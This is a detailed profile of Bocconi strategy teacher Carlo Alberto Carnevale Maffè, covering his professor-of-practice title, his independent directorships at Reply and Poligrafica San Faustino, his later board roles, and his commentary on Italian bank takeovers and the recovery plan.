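# Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè: strategy teacher, company director and economic commentator

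## Education, teaching and publications

Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè teaches business strategy at SDA Bocconi School of Management in Milan, sits on company boards and comments on the economy in the Italian press and on radio and television. He has a wider audience than most management teachers. According to his faculty profile, SDA Bocconi's *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffe'*, he is an economic editorialist for the news service of Mediaset, Italy's largest private broadcaster, and has coordinated programmes for the radio stations Radio24 and Radio Capital. He speaks there as a professor at Bocconi, which has some prestige in Italy. Mario Monti, the economist who became prime minister during the debt crisis of 2011, had been the university's rector and then its president.

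Ferdinando Bocconi founded Bocconi University in 1902. Under its *Statute* (2024), it is a private, non-profit institution funded mainly by income from its own activities, and private institutions appoint most of its board. It was the first university in Italy to grant a degree in economics, and it started its management school, SDA Bocconi, in 1971, according to *Bocconi University*, its entry on the recruitment site Academic Positions. Under the statute, SDA Bocconi's role is to teach people with work experience, do applied research and pass knowledge on to firms and others outside the university.

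Carnevale Maffè graduated cum laude in political science, with a focus on social research methods, from the University of Milan, a state university separate from Bocconi. He then took a master's in international economics and management, also cum laude, at SDA Bocconi. Neither SDA Bocconi nor the biographies published by event organisers give the year of either degree. The school lists no doctorate, which a research career usually requires, and this is consistent with the title he holds.

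### What a professor of practice is

Carnevale Maffè's title is Associate Professor of Practice of Strategy and Entrepreneurship. A professor of practice holds a teaching post mainly because of professional experience, rather than the academic research that earns an ordinary professor the post.

Bocconi University's *General University Rules* (2024) distinguish full and associate professors from professors of practice. Full and associate professors have tenure under Italian administrative law, or a Bocconi post of equal standing. Professors of practice are classed as "other professors" and have permanent or fixed-term contracts. Departments take part in choosing new faculty. Full and associate professors vote in their department's council, which professors of practice may attend without a vote. Only full and associate professors can direct a degree programme, and only full professors can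 become dean of a school or head of a department.

Ca' Foscari Challenge School's *Regolamento per il conferimento del titolo di Professor of Practice* requires deep professional experience and a proven ability to pass it on. The title is purely honorary at the Venetian school and brings no employment, so the comparison with SDA Bocconi is limited. SDA Bocconi has a broader idea of the role. When it presented three new professors of practice in October 2023, it expected them to produce "new, influential knowledge" for businesses and institutions, and it brought in one of them, the former French defence minister Sylvie Goulard, to develop research projects on sustainability and finance. A professor of practice can therefore do research, but enters the job by a different route from other professors.

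The general rules may not fit Carnevale Maffè in every detail. His rank is "SDA Associate Professor of Practice", which Bocconi University's faculty directory lists separately from "Associate Professor" and "Professor of Practice", and SDA Bocconi has its own regulation. However the rules are read, though, he is not an associate professor in the ordinary academic sense.

His other biographies leave the words "of practice" out of his title, so a reader could easily misunderstand his position. UPA, the Italian advertisers' association, calls him "Associate Professor of Strategy" in *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè* (2023). Encompass, a website about European affairs, calls him "Professor of Strategic and Entrepreneurial Management" in *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffé*, and Coursera, the online course platform, calls him a "senior lecturer" in *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè*. Speakers usually supply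 such texts and organisers often trim them, so it is hard to know who dropped the words.

### Teaching in Milan and abroad

SDA Bocconi places him in its strategy and operations group, with innovation as his research domain. He teaches there on new business models, high-impact technologies, the circular economy, competitive intelligence (the systematic study of rivals and markets) and artificial intelligence. His connection with corporate governance comes from his board seats, not his teaching there.

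He also teaches younger students in the university's Department of Management and Technology. Bocconi University's *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffe'* lists his courses there as Management Consulting and DigitaLab. For 2023/2024, Bocconi University added a seminar on corporate strategy and a "Trend Lab" on sustainability, welfare, AI and blockchain. At SDA Bocconi he has taught on the MBA and on the master's in fashion, experience and design. The school gave him its teaching prize, the Premio per la Didattica, in 2008, the only entry under grants and honours on his profile.

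Biographies differ on his role in the school's Master in Strategy. SDA Bocconi calls him its former coordinator. UPA called him its "responsabile", or head, in 2023, and a 2022 conference biography, *Prof. Carlo Alberto Carnevale-Maffé*, calls him its director. All three titles can describe the person who runs a course, so it seems safe to say that he ran it and no longer does. He may also have founded it. *Carlo Alberto Carnevale Maffè* (2017), published by the magazine eastwest, which hosted him at a forum in Naples, calls him "founder and coordinator", and a 2026 UPA biography calls him only "founder". Nothing contradicts this claim, but the school's own profile does not confirm it.

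According to his SDA Bocconi profile, he taught "at Bocconi" in executive programmes "with" the Wharton School, New York University's Stern School, HEC Paris, Steinbeis University Berlin, the International Management Institute in New Delhi and the Athens University of Economics. The wording suggests that Bocconi ran these courses jointly with the other schools, which is not the same as his holding a post at Wharton. The profile separately lists him as a visiting lecturer at Columbia's business school in New York. Coursera instead describes him as a visiting professor at both Columbia and Stern.

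Other biographies list further teaching. eastwest includes a media MBA in Berlin and a master's in intelligence at the University of Malta. UPA added Warwick in 2023, and its undated *CarloAlberto Carnevale-Maffé* lists Mumbai and St. Mary's College of California. The most substantial addition is in UPA's 2026 biography, which describes him, in the present tense, as a professor at both SDA Bocconi and HEC Lausanne, the business faculty of the University of Lausanne. SDA Bocconi's profile does not mention Lausanne, and the UPA biography gives neither his rank there nor a starting date.

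### The 2001 article on European banking

His publications are mostly for managers rather than research journals, which fits the label "professor of practice". The main exception is an article in *Long Range Planning*, an academic strategy journal. One of its eight authors is listed as "C. A. Carnevale".

Flier, van den Bosch and colleagues (2001), in *The Changing Landscape of the European Financial Services Sector*, asked how quickly new technology and new regulation spread through the financial sector of five EU countries, with a focus on 1990 to 1999, and whether national differences in that pace were shrinking. Three of the authors explained the method in a Dutch article on the same research. Flier, van den Bosch and Volberda (2002), in *Het veranderende landschap in de Europese financiële sector*, took each change in turn and found which of the five countries (Britain, France, Italy,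 the Netherlands and Sweden) had adopted it first. They counted how many years later each of the others followed, then added up the delays. A small total means that a change reached all five countries at nearly the same time. Some of their results:

| Change | First adopter | Italy's delay in years | Total delay, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine network | Sweden, 1972 | 11 | 50 |
| Free setting of interest rates | Britain, 1979 | 11 | 30 |
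| End of capital controls | Britain, 1979 | 11 | 36 |
| Card payment in shops | France, 1984 | 2 | 13 |
| Electronic purse | Netherlands, 1989 | 5 | 30 |
| Internet banking | Sweden, 1995 | 1 | 7 |

Cash machines took 14 years to spread from Sweden to Britain, the last of the five countries to get them, while internet banking reached all five within two years. From evidence like this, Flier and colleagues concluded that country-specific patterns had faded substantially, industry-wide ones were emerging and change was spreading faster, though they called their findings preliminary. They expected a "hyper-competitive landscape" early in the new century, which would force established firms to keep renewing themselves.

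The caution was warranted. Regulatory convergence is partly built in, because the Dutch article counts the euro's single launch date, 1 January 1999, as a delay of zero for all five countries, even though Britain and Sweden kept their own currencies. The trend in technology is uneven, since the electronic purse came five years after card payment in shops and took far longer to spread. Flier and colleagues admitted that the pattern was less clear here. They also left the Netherlands, which still had no full-service virtual bank in mid-2001, out of the total for that technology, although including it should have raised the total. Much of the case for faster technological spread therefore depends on internet banking. The finding about Italy looks firmer, since its delays on the seven technologies add up to 47 years, the most of the five countries.

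The project came from Rotterdam. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Strategic Renewal of European Financial Incumbents*, Flier recounts that his supervisors, Frans van den Bosch and Henk Volberda, won a grant to study how large European companies renew themselves, and that he helped to set up the research and form a team of partners. One chapter of the thesis has the same title as the article. Carnevale Maffè is fourth in the list of authors, right after the three from Rotterdam, and the names after his include scholars from business schools in France, Sweden and Norway. Judging only from the names, he was probably the Italian partner, who supplied or checked the Italian material. If so, he made a real contribution to the study but did not design it.

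SDA Bocconi also credits him with a best paper nomination at the Academy of Management, the main scholarly association in the field, but does not name the paper or the year.

### Business cases and books for managers

Business cases are a more typical product of his job. A case describes a real company facing a difficult decision or enjoying a puzzling success. Students read it before class, then debate what the managers should do or why they did so well. Carnevale Maffè has written or co-written cases on Google, Facebook, Groupon, Telecom Italia, BMW's Mini, the shoemakers Tod's and Geox, the IT firm Reply and the bank Mediolanum. The Tod's and Geox cases date from 2005, as do cases on the mobile operator H3G and the business news channel CFN/CNBC.

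A strategy class could, for example, use Geox to study how a winemaker got past companies that had made shoes for generations. Its founder, Mario Moretti Polegato, had studied winemaking and joined his family's wine company, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mario Moretti Polegato*. In the early 1990s, he cut holes in the soles of his sneakers with a pocketknife because his feet were hot. He then spent several years developing a membrane that would let feet breathe through a rubber sole. Geox entered the shoe business in 1995 and by the first half of 2009 had sales of $653 million, according to a Hong Kong teaching case, the Asia Case Research Centre's *Geox*.

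The way Geox's activities fitted together explains its lead more convincingly than its patent does. Students will probably mention the patent first, but patents expire, rivals can look for another way to ventilate a shoe, and many patented inventions never sell. No single activity, such as design, production or retailing, explains the lead either. In strategy, two activities are complementary if doing more of one raises the payoff from doing more of the other. For example, an advertisement for a breathing sole earns more if shops can demonstrate the sole, and the demonstration earns more if customers have seen the advertisement.

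Fit of this kind is hard to copy. If success depends on five linked choices and a rival has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all five right is about 33% (0.8⁵). And if the choices bring benefits only in combination, a rival that gets four right may gain very little.

Carnevale Maffè's own case may lead students to a different conclusion. Still, this reasoning suits a teacher whose first listed subject is new business models, because a business model describes how a firm's activities together make money.

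His other writing is mostly short. The six "recent publications" on his SDA Bocconi profile, dated 2012 to 2024, consist of one book and 43 pages of chapters and essays. Two of the essays appeared in supplements to *Harvard Business Review Italia*: "Elogio dell'incertezza" ("In Praise of Uncertainty", 2012) and a piece on managing change (2014). He and F. Saviozzi wrote two chapters for the Italian edition of Frank Sennett's book on Groupon, the discount voucher company. One of them is about who really gains from an "unbeatable" discount. The latest publication, a 2024 chapter written with R. Porcu and A. Tola, is about "everything-as-a-service", the shift from selling goods to selling their use.

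Egea, Bocconi's publishing house, published *G Factor. Storie di imprese che crescono con Google* ("stories of companies that grow with Google") in 2018. The book applies the business-case approach at book length. It has a weakness common in success stories, because its companies were picked for having grown and readers cannot tell how many others used the same tools without growing.

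## Company boards, investment funds and public advisory work

Carnevale Maffè has sat on company boards since at least July 2005, when he joined the board of Reply, an IT consulting group from Turin. At Reply and at the printing company Poligrafica San Faustino, he was an independent director, a board member with no executive powers and no ties to the company or its owners that could sway his judgment. Both companies were listed on Milan's main stock market and had to publish yearly reports on their boards, which give his attendance and pay. Biographies are the main source for most of his later roles.

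### What an independent director does

Independent directors are there mainly to protect shareholders who have no say in running the company. If a family owns half of a company and sells the company a warehouse worth €1 million for €1.5 million, the family gains €500,000 on the sale and loses only half of that through its shares. It ends up €250,000 ahead, at the other shareholders' expense. Managers who owe their jobs to the family are unlikely to object, but an independent director might.

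Two sets of rules define the role in Italy, and Pirelli's dossier on appointing directors, *Fascicolo normativa nomina amministratori*, includes extracts from both. The finance law of 1998 is binding and requires at least one independent director on a listed company's board, or two if the board has more than seven members. The corporate governance code is voluntary, and a company that adopts it may depart from a recommendation if it explains why. The committee that writes the code approved the current version in January 2020 (Comitato per la Corporate Governance, 2020). Carnevale Maffè served at Reply and Poligrafica under earlier versions.

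Poligrafica S. Faustino's *Relazione sul governo societario e gli assetti proprietari* (2013) lists the tests that the company applied to him. Under the main ones, a director is not independent if he:

- controls the company or has notable influence over it
- has been its chairman, an executive director or a senior manager in the last three years
- has a significant commercial, financial or professional relationship with the company or the people who run it, or had one in the previous year
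- has received significant pay from it beyond his fixed fee in the last three years, including bonuses or shares
- has been a director for more than nine of the last twelve years
- is married to one of its directors or is a relative up to the fourth degree.

Unlike an independent director, a paid adviser works for the managers, who can stop hiring him. A consultant who earned significant fees from Poligrafica therefore could not have been an independent director there. An independent director could still advise other companies, and Carnevale Maffè's biography in the same report mentions such work. A chairman leads the board and sometimes runs the company too. At both Poligrafica and Reply, the chairman was also a chief executive and a large shareholder.

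### Poligrafica San Faustino

Poligrafica, from Castrezzato near Brescia, printed advertising material and labels and distributed office supplies. Five members of the Frigoli family owned about 45% of its shares at the end of 2012. In April 2010 they proposed the only list of candidates for the board, and it received every vote. The seven directors elected were the five Frigolis and the two independent directors that stock exchange rules required, Carnevale Maffè and Alberto Piantoni, a former chief executive of the coffee pot maker Bialetti.

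The family thus chose the people who were supposed to monitor it. This was legal and is common in Italy, where shareholders vote on lists of candidates and the largest owner's list usually wins most of the seats. Other shareholders with a large enough stake could have proposed a list of their own, but none did.

Poligrafica S. Faustino's *Relazione sulla remunerazione* (2012) gives a detailed picture of what the job involved. On 29 April 2011, the shareholders set the board's total pay at €857,144. The pay committee met the same day to discuss how to divide it. Its three members were Carnevale Maffè, Piantoni and Francesco Frigoli, who had no executive role at the parent company but did at a subsidiary. The meeting took about fifteen minutes and was the committee's only one that year. The fixed amounts add up exactly to the total:

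| Directors | Fixed pay each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three managing directors, all Frigolis | €268,500 | €805,500 |
| Four other directors, including Carnevale Maffè | €12,911 | €51,644 |
| Whole board | | €857,144 |

Carnevale Maffè's share was 1.5%. He received no committee fees, bonus or expense reimbursement, and he owned no shares in the company. His fee equals 25 million lire at the official euro conversion rate, so it was probably set before the euro and not raised since.

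The committee had little to decide about fixed pay, since the owners had just set the total. There was more to discuss about bonuses. On the same day, the board approved a bonus scale for the managing directors, from €60,000 if operating profit reached €700,000 to €300,000 if it reached €6 million. According to Poligrafica S. Faustino, however, the committee met only to discuss how to divide the fixed-pay total. The company had no pay policy in 2011, yet in February 2012 the committee judged that the company had substantially followed the code's principles on pay.

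This looks like a weak check on a controlling family. The independent directors had a majority on the committee but only two of the board's seven seats, and the family could leave them off its next list. But a small fixed fee and no shares are roughly the right terms for an independent director. A Bocconi professor with other posts could afford to lose €12,911 a year, so he could disagree with the family at little financial risk.

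One short meeting is also not a fair measure of his work there, since the pay committee had already met twice by early March 2012. After hearing the committee's views that February, the board postponed bonus payments to the end of the year, because the company had not been following the code's advice to defer them.

He had more to do on the control and risk committee, which he chaired. In 2012 the committee met three times, for about an hour each time, and the board met seven times, for an average of an hour and forty minutes. He attended every meeting, nearly 15 hours in total. That excludes preparation, the pay committee and two meetings that the independent directors held on their own, one about the possible sale of the company's hand-packing business and the other about the budget.

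The control committee's strongest power was over deals between the company and its directors, main shareholders or other related parties. The board needed the committee's approval for such deals, so the committee could have blocked an overpriced warehouse deal. It could spend up to €30,000 on outside experts for each deal. Ordinary deals on market terms were exempt, as were deals under €120,000 that carried no special risk.

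The committee also had to monitor the autonomy of the internal auditor, who looks for weaknesses in how a company runs itself. In November 2012 it supported the appointment of Massimiliano Frigoli as head of internal audit, a role he had held since 2005. Poligrafica S. Faustino does not say whether he was related to the five owners, but his surname suggests he was. If so, a stricter committee might have refused to support him, because it is hard to audit relatives impartially.

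Carnevale Maffè's term as a Poligrafica director ran until the shareholders approved the 2012 accounts, which would normally have happened in spring 2013. Reply still listed him as a Poligrafica director in March 2014, so he was probably re-elected.

### Reply

He was on Reply's board from 28 July 2005 to 23 April 2015, according to Reply's *2015 Report on Corporate Governance*. Reply was also family-controlled, though much larger. Its founder, Mario Rizzante, was chairman and chief executive and controlled about 53% of the shares, nearly all through the family's holding company, Alika. Reply's *Report on Corporate Governance and Ownership Structure 2013* (2014) records that the shareholders elected the board from Alika's list in April 2012. Two other executive directors were also named Rizzante.

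Carnevale Maffè attended all six of Reply's board meetings in 2012, when the other two independent directors each missed at least one, according to the company's *2012 Report on Corporate Governance*. He attended all five in 2013 and missed none in 2015 before he left. He also attended every meeting of his two committees from 2012 to 2014, ten on control and risk and four on pay.

Reply's *Annual Report on Remuneration* (2013) puts his pay for 2013 at €30,000, with no committee fees or bonus. The six executive directors each received between €700,000 and €1.1 million, including their pay from subsidiaries. He received €10,000 for his last months, from January to April 2015, according to Reply's *Annual Report on Remuneration* (2016).

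On 27 April 2012, the board appointed him to its remuneration and nominating committee, alongside Fausto Forti, a logistics executive who chaired it, and Marco Mezzalama, a computing professor in Turin. All three were independent, so the Rizzantes had no seat on the committee that made proposals about their pay. The pay it considered included the executive directors' profit shares, which came to €2.6 million for 2013.

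In March 2014 the board took responsibility for nominations back from the committee because, according to Reply's *Annual Financial Report 2014*, ownership was concentrated and the shareholders already chose the candidates when they presented their lists. This was realistic, since Alika had more than half of the votes and could elect most of the board whatever a committee recommended.

The length of his tenure raises a more serious doubt about his independence. By July 2014 he had been a director for nine years, the code's usual limit for being considered independent. Reply's board decided not to apply the limit to him, citing the "authority, reputation and moral statute" of its independent directors. It had already made the same exception for Mezzalama and Forti. From July 2014 until the April 2015 election, all of Reply's independent directors were therefore over the limit, and the three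 made up both committees.

The decision was within the rules, because the code offers its criteria as examples and the legal definition of independence, which Reply assessed separately, sets no limit on years of service. But the board's reason was weak. The code's limit exists because directors who work with the same managers for a decade tend to become their friends, or at least reluctant to embarrass them, and a good reputation does not prevent this. The board would have been more convincing if it had cited occasions when the three directors had opposed management.

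At the next election, two new directors replaced Carnevale Maffè and Mezzalama, while Forti stayed on. The reason may have been the nine-year limit, a gender-balance law that first applied to Reply's board at that election, or both. The three independent directors had all been men, and one of the newcomers was a woman.

One of his business cases is also about Reply. An author who has sat on a company's board can explain its decisions better than an outsider, but also has reasons to write favourably about it. Teachers who use the case should tell students that he spent ten years on Reply's board.

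### Later boards and funds

His more recent board seats include ILPRA, which makes packaging machines, and Lindbergh, which runs logistics for maintenance technicians. Both companies joined Euronext Growth Milan, the Milan stock market for small and medium-sized companies, formerly called AIM Italia. Its rules are lighter than the main market's and do not require the yearly governance and pay reports that make his time at Reply easy to follow. His term at ILPRA runs until the shareholders approve the 2026 accounts, probably in spring 2027. ILPRA's English website lists every director as "Chief Executive Officer", evidently by mistake.

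The fullest lists of his roles at unlisted companies are in the 2023 *Personal Profile* from UPA, the advertisers' association, and in the biography UPA used in 2026.

| Role | 2023 biography | 2026 biography |
|---|---|---|
| Sector of his independent directorships | "Technology & Finance" | "Technology & Artificial Intelligence" |
| ASM Energia, an energy company in the A2A utility group | Chairman | Chairman |
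| Smart Bank | Chairman | Not mentioned |
| Fondazione Riccagioia, for research on farming technology | Chairman | Not mentioned |
| United Ventures, a venture capital fund | Independent director | Not named, but "venture capital funds" |
| Kirey Group, an IT company | Not mentioned | Director |
| Deda Group, an IT company | Not mentioned | Director |

Neither biography gives a start or end date for any of these roles. He probably joined Kirey and Deda and left Smart Bank and Riccagioia between 2023 and 2026, but this is only a guess, because short biographies leave things out. The ASM Energia post is the best supported, since it appears in both. Dates would be useful to his audience. Someone who heard him discuss energy prices on television in 2023, for instance, would want to know that he chaired an energy company.

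Most of the named roles are not independent directorships. He is or was chairman of three of these organisations, and UPA calls him a director of Kirey and Deda, without describing him as independent. Such directors can be honest and useful, but they have not necessarily passed the independence tests that Poligrafica and Reply applied.

Venture capital managers use other people's money to buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to make up for the failures. They can lose money for years before anyone is sure that they chose badly. An independent director can therefore be valuable to a fund's investors, particularly when the managers have to value companies whose shares aren't traded.

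The label changed from "Technology & Finance" to "Technology & Artificial Intelligence" partly because his posts changed, with a bank leaving the list and two IT companies joining it, and partly because of fashion. In 2013, his biography in Poligrafica's governance report placed his directorships in "Technology, Media and Telecommunications" and gave as examples Reply, which fits, and Poligrafica itself, which was mostly a printer. The newest label also fits some of the companies poorly, since a maker of packaging machines and a logistics company may well use AI but are not in the AI business. The label is poor evidence that he has experience overseeing companies that build AI. His posts at Kirey and Deda are better evidence, although IT companies do many other things.

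He may have held further directorships abroad. The biography that Reply published in 2013 and 2014 says he was a director of the American and Indian branches of industrial companies, but it does not name the companies.

### Public advisory work

The same biography lists him as a member of the European Commission's steering committee on "E-business Policies", under the department for enterprise. Poligrafica's 2013 report also mentions the committee, but the two companies' texts are so alike that both probably came from him, so they count as one source. Neither text gives the date he joined or describes the committee's work, and neither UPA biography mentions the committee. A steering committee like this would normally advise the officials who make the decisions.

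Reply described Carnevale Maffè as economic adviser to the Marisa Bellisario Foundation, which promotes women's careers, and as scientific director of an ABI Lab prize for innovation in banking services. ABI Lab is the Italian banking association's research centre, and according to UPA he was also on its board.

His best-known public appointment was to the Italian government's Covid-19 data task force. Paola Pisano, then minister for innovation, set it up in March 2020 with 74 experts to advise on the use of data and technology against the virus. Some of them compared proposals for a contact-tracing app, which warns people that they have been near someone infected. The government chose one called Immuni and launched it that June.

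UPA's biographies confirm his membership of the task force but not what he worked on. In 2023, UPA described it as the Italian government's task force "for the COVID-19 emergency". In 2026, UPA described it as the government's task force for the European Commission's "E-Health Network", a body in which EU countries coordinate their digital health policies. The first description is accurate, because the task force advised the Italian government. The second makes a national appointment sound like a European one, though it may have a basis in fact, since the network issued common guidance on contact-tracing apps in April 2020 and Italy's experts had to take it into account.

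## Economic commentary in the press, on air and online

Carnevale Maffè is probably best known for his commentary, which differs from research and reporting. When one bank bids for another, a reporter finds out the price and who is likely to accept it. A researcher might compare fifty past mergers to see whether customers ended up paying more for their loans. A columnist argues that the bid should or shouldn't go ahead, usually within days. The columnist may well be right, but referees haven't checked the argument as they would a journal article, so readers have to judge it for themselves.

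SDA Bocconi also lists him as a member of the "Italian Association of Professional Journalists", presumably the Order of Journalists, which keeps Italy's professional register. The register has separate lists for people who work only as journalists and for people who earn regular fees from journalism while doing another job. A business school teacher with several board seats would normally be on the second list.

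### How he became a regular voice

The longest dated record of his commentary is his author page at Formiche, an Italian magazine on politics and economics, which lists articles from December 2012 to September 2026. The earliest is about the political programme of Mario Monti, Bocconi's former president, and has the words "merits, flaws and imaginary numbers" in its title.

His subjects vary widely. In September 2018 he compared the new Starbucks roastery in Milan to Willy Wonka's chocolate factory. That November he supported the high-speed railway between Turin and Lyon, arguing that costs and benefits were not the only things that mattered. In 2023 he wrote that Europe had too many telecoms operators for any to reach an efficient scale, and that governments should stop charging them exorbitant licence fees. In his September 2026 article he compared world trade to dozens of group chats,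 some of them secret, in which countries often tell different groups different things.

According to his biography on the same page, which gives no dates, he also works with the newspapers Il Sole 24 Ore and Corriere della Sera and the business channel CNBC International. In February 2025 he wrote about bank takeovers for the financial newspaper Milano Finanza.

His broadcasting is harder to date. UPA still listed his Mediaset role in 2026, so it appears to be current. Formiche describes him as the presenter of a regular slot on Radio 24, which may be a different job from coordinating programmes there. None of these biographies names a programme or gives a year for his broadcasting work, and none mentions a television talk show or a podcast.

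His handle on Twitter, now X, was @carloalberto, according to slides he presented in March 2022. He was probably an early user, because people who joined late rarely got a handle made only of common first names.

He likes wordplay and provocation, in talks as well as in print. His slides for a banking conference on Lake Maggiore, *La tempesta imperfetta* ("the imperfect storm"; Carnevale Maffé, 2025), open with Giorgione's painting *The Tempest*. Two of his three topics were "Short US!?" and "Long EU??", traders' language for betting against America and on Europe. He argued that the United States had turned from a guarantor of stability into a source of uncertainty.

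### Bank takeovers

Early in 2025, three large takeover bids were under way among Italian banks. UniCredit, one of the country's two biggest banks, was bidding for Banco BPM of Milan. Monte dei Paschi di Siena (MPS), which the state had rescued in 2017 and still partly owned, was bidding for the investment bank Mediobanca. BPER, from Modena, was bidding for Banca Popolare di Sondrio. Each bidder offered the target's shareholders its own shares instead of cash.

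The government can block takeovers of strategic companies, or attach conditions to them, under a law known as the "golden power". Carnevale Maffè objected to the way politicians were talking about using it. MOW's *Orcel UniCredit sfida Castagna Banco Bpm*, an article in an Italian online magazine, summarises and quotes his Milano Finanza column. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A government should judge similar bids by the same standard.
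2. Officials did not. They accepted BPER's bid as natural consolidation and welcomed MPS's as a "legitimate market operation", but they received UniCredit's coldly and raised the golden power without a concrete explanation.
3. The UniCredit and BPER bids fitted the European Central Bank's criteria for consolidation on a continental scale, while attempts to keep savings under national control put Europe's banking union at risk.
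4. Politicians should therefore leave the outcome to a competitive and transparent market.

He made the second point more sharply elsewhere in the column, arguing that institutions lose credibility when they treat friends' bids as market operations but apply the golden power to "barely tolerated acquaintances".

This is the best part of his argument, because the government was part-owner of one bidder, MPS, while it decided how to treat another. MPS needed to issue new shares to pay for Mediobanca, and the Treasury approved the issue, according to Equita's *I 50 della finanza* (2025), a set of profiles of leading Italian financiers.

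The economy minister took the opposing view, that a bid of such importance should be "agreed with the government". Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, also stressed that Banco BPM was Italian. *UniCredit scala BPM e ha diritto di farlo*, an article on the Catholic news site Daily Compass, answered that the French bank Crédit Agricole owned 9% of Banco BPM and the American fund manager BlackRock 5%, and that the European Central Bank supervised both banks anyway.

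A better reply to Carnevale Maffè is that the bids were different. UniCredit still had a bank in Russia three years into the war in Ukraine. In April 2025 the government allowed its bid on several conditions, including that it leave Russia. An administrative court in Rome upheld that condition in July but struck down part of the rest. His complaint that ministers had given no concrete reasons was fair in February, but by the summer a court had accepted at least one of their reasons.

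His third step is weaker because all three bids were between Italian banks, so none would have directly integrated banking across Europe. UniCredit had a stake of nearly 30% in Commerzbank, but the German bank wanted to stay independent. He could reply that banks need to be large at home before they can expand abroad. But mergers at home can reduce the competition he wants. The European Commission cleared UniCredit's bid only on condition that it sell 209 branches, because the two banks overlapped so much in northern Italy.

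A fourth bid followed in April, when Mediobanca offered €6.3 billion for Banca Generali, a private bank belonging to the insurer Generali. Mediobanca planned to pay with its 13.1% stake in Generali. It announced the offer only days after Generali's shareholders voted on a new board, according to MOW's *Perché la mossa di Mediobanca spariglia il risiko bancario*.

| Bid | How it ended |
|---|---|
| UniCredit for Banco BPM | UniCredit withdrew in July 2025 |
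| BPER for Popolare di Sondrio | BPER won control in July 2025 |
| Mediobanca for Banca Generali | Mediobanca's shareholders rejected the plan in August 2025 |
| MPS for Mediobanca | MPS won control in September 2025 |

Mediobanca announced in March 2026 that a plan to merge it into MPS had been approved, at 2.45 MPS shares for each Mediobanca share.

Officials had welcomed the two bids that succeeded and been cool towards the one that failed. That fits Carnevale Maffè's suspicion, but price also mattered. Banco BPM's chief executive, Giuseppe Castagna, had called UniCredit's offer "a proposal at a discount", and few of the bank's shareholders accepted it.

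The Banca Generali bid is a harder test of his faith in the market, because no minister had to block it. Mediobanca had a respectable business case. In *Approvati i risultati di esercizio al 31 marzo 2025* (2025), it forecast that the combined group would have €4.4 billion in revenue, 45% of it from wealth management, and €1.5 billion in net profit. But the bid was also a defence against MPS. Alberto Nagel, then Mediobanca's chief executive, hoped to bring the shareholders' vote forward to 21 August and said the offer might reach the market before MPS's had ended, according to FIRSTonline's *Mediobanca celebrates record results and accelerates its takeover bid for Banca Generali*.

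Some shareholders had reasonable doubts. One complained, in Mediobanca's *Risposte alle domande dei soci* (2025), that the terms of the future partnership with Generali were still undetermined. "Invisible hand" is a poor description of this market, because a few investors owned parts of the bidder, the target and the asset being sought. Delfin, the Del Vecchio family's holding company, which abstained in the vote, was Mediobanca's largest shareholder and also owned large stakes in MPS and Generali.

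Consolidation can also hurt people who depend on local banks. Il Sussidiario, an Italian news site, reports that since about 2008 the number of bank branches in Italy has fallen from over 34,000 to about 20,000, and the number of banks from about 800 to 430. Some small lenders seemed to be doing well. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Ecco cosa si nasconde dietro l'attacco in Borsa alle nostre banche* cites Mediobanca research on the main *popolari*, whose share of lending to local economies rose from 22% to 25.5% between 2005 and 2014. *Popolari* are cooperative banks in which each member has one vote, whatever the size of their stake.

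People often cite Germany as a rich country that kept its small banks. In 2015, when Italy's parliament was debating a decree to turn the largest *popolari* into ordinary companies, the head of the stock market regulator used this example in his testimony, *Audizione nell'ambito dell'esame del disegno di legge C. 2844* (Vegas, 2015). He counted over a thousand German cooperative banks with a very large share of the system's assets, though he included the Sparkassen, savings banks that mostly belong to local governments.

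These figures show that small banks can survive, but not that they lend well. A bank can gain market share in a recession by lending to companies that stronger banks have turned down, and two *popolari* in the Veneto collapsed in 2017 under bad loans. *Il Sussidiario* similarly argues that local lending softened the crisis but left a large volume of problem loans. On balance, Carnevale Maffè's case for letting banks merge is reasonable, but it is a better argument against political favouritism than for any particular merger.

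### The recovery plan

After the pandemic, the European Union lent or gave Italy about €200 billion, the core of a national recovery plan known as the PNRR. Giuseppe Conte's government sent a draft to parliament in January 2021, and Mario Draghi's submitted a revised plan to Brussels that April. Carnevale Maffè thought the plan rested on a basic mistake. Carnevale Maffè (2022) asked in *PNRR*, a set of slides from that March, whether Italy was investing enough in digital and soft skills, and answered on the first page: "Spoiler: no".

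His first premise is that the EU intended the European money mainly to change what European industry produces in digital and green technology, and only secondarily to stimulate spending. In his view, public money therefore does most good when it helps create new industrial specialisations, with private investors sharing the cost and the state promising to buy some of the results.

The second premise is that some stages of the digital industry have a much wider reach than others. Processors, AI algorithms and cybersecurity designs can sell worldwide. Cloud computing centres mainly serve a region, while networks and everyday applications have only local effects. A country that wants to export should therefore invest in the early stages.

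Third, he argued that Italy was mostly doing the opposite by buying existing computers and software for local government. Much of that money goes abroad. If a town hall spends €1,000 on a laptop and €700 of that goes to foreign companies, only €300 adds to Italian output. He compared such spending to digging holes in data centres and filling them with scrap software, a play on Keynes's remark that even paying people to dig holes would reduce unemployment.

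He supported this with the plan's own estimates of its multiplier, the total extra output from each euro of spending. They were 0.7 in the low scenario, 0.9 in the middle one and 1.2 in the high one. He called the plan a "de-multiplier", which is fair for the first two scenarios, where output would rise by less than the amount spent, but not for the third. The estimates also don't show that his alternative would do better, since investment in new technology can take a decade or more to pay off.

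His last premise is that, in fairness to the young people who will have to repay the money, it should build industries for them rather than pay for "bonuses and perks" for their elders. Nearly two-thirds of Italy's money came as loans, and the plan put about €14 billion into the "superbonus", a tax credit worth 110% of the cost of making homes more energy-efficient. The work has some lasting value, but paying owners more than the full cost of renovating their homes was very generous.

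Several economists had criticised the January 2021 draft on other grounds. According to an article reposted from lavoce.info, an economics site, its projects lacked measurable goals, such as a set number of new companies or jobs for young people. Cesaratto (2021), in *Next degeneration EU*, thought the European fund was too small and too slow to support either demand or industrial capacity. If so, moving money from demand to supply, as Carnevale Maffè wanted, would not have solved the main problem.

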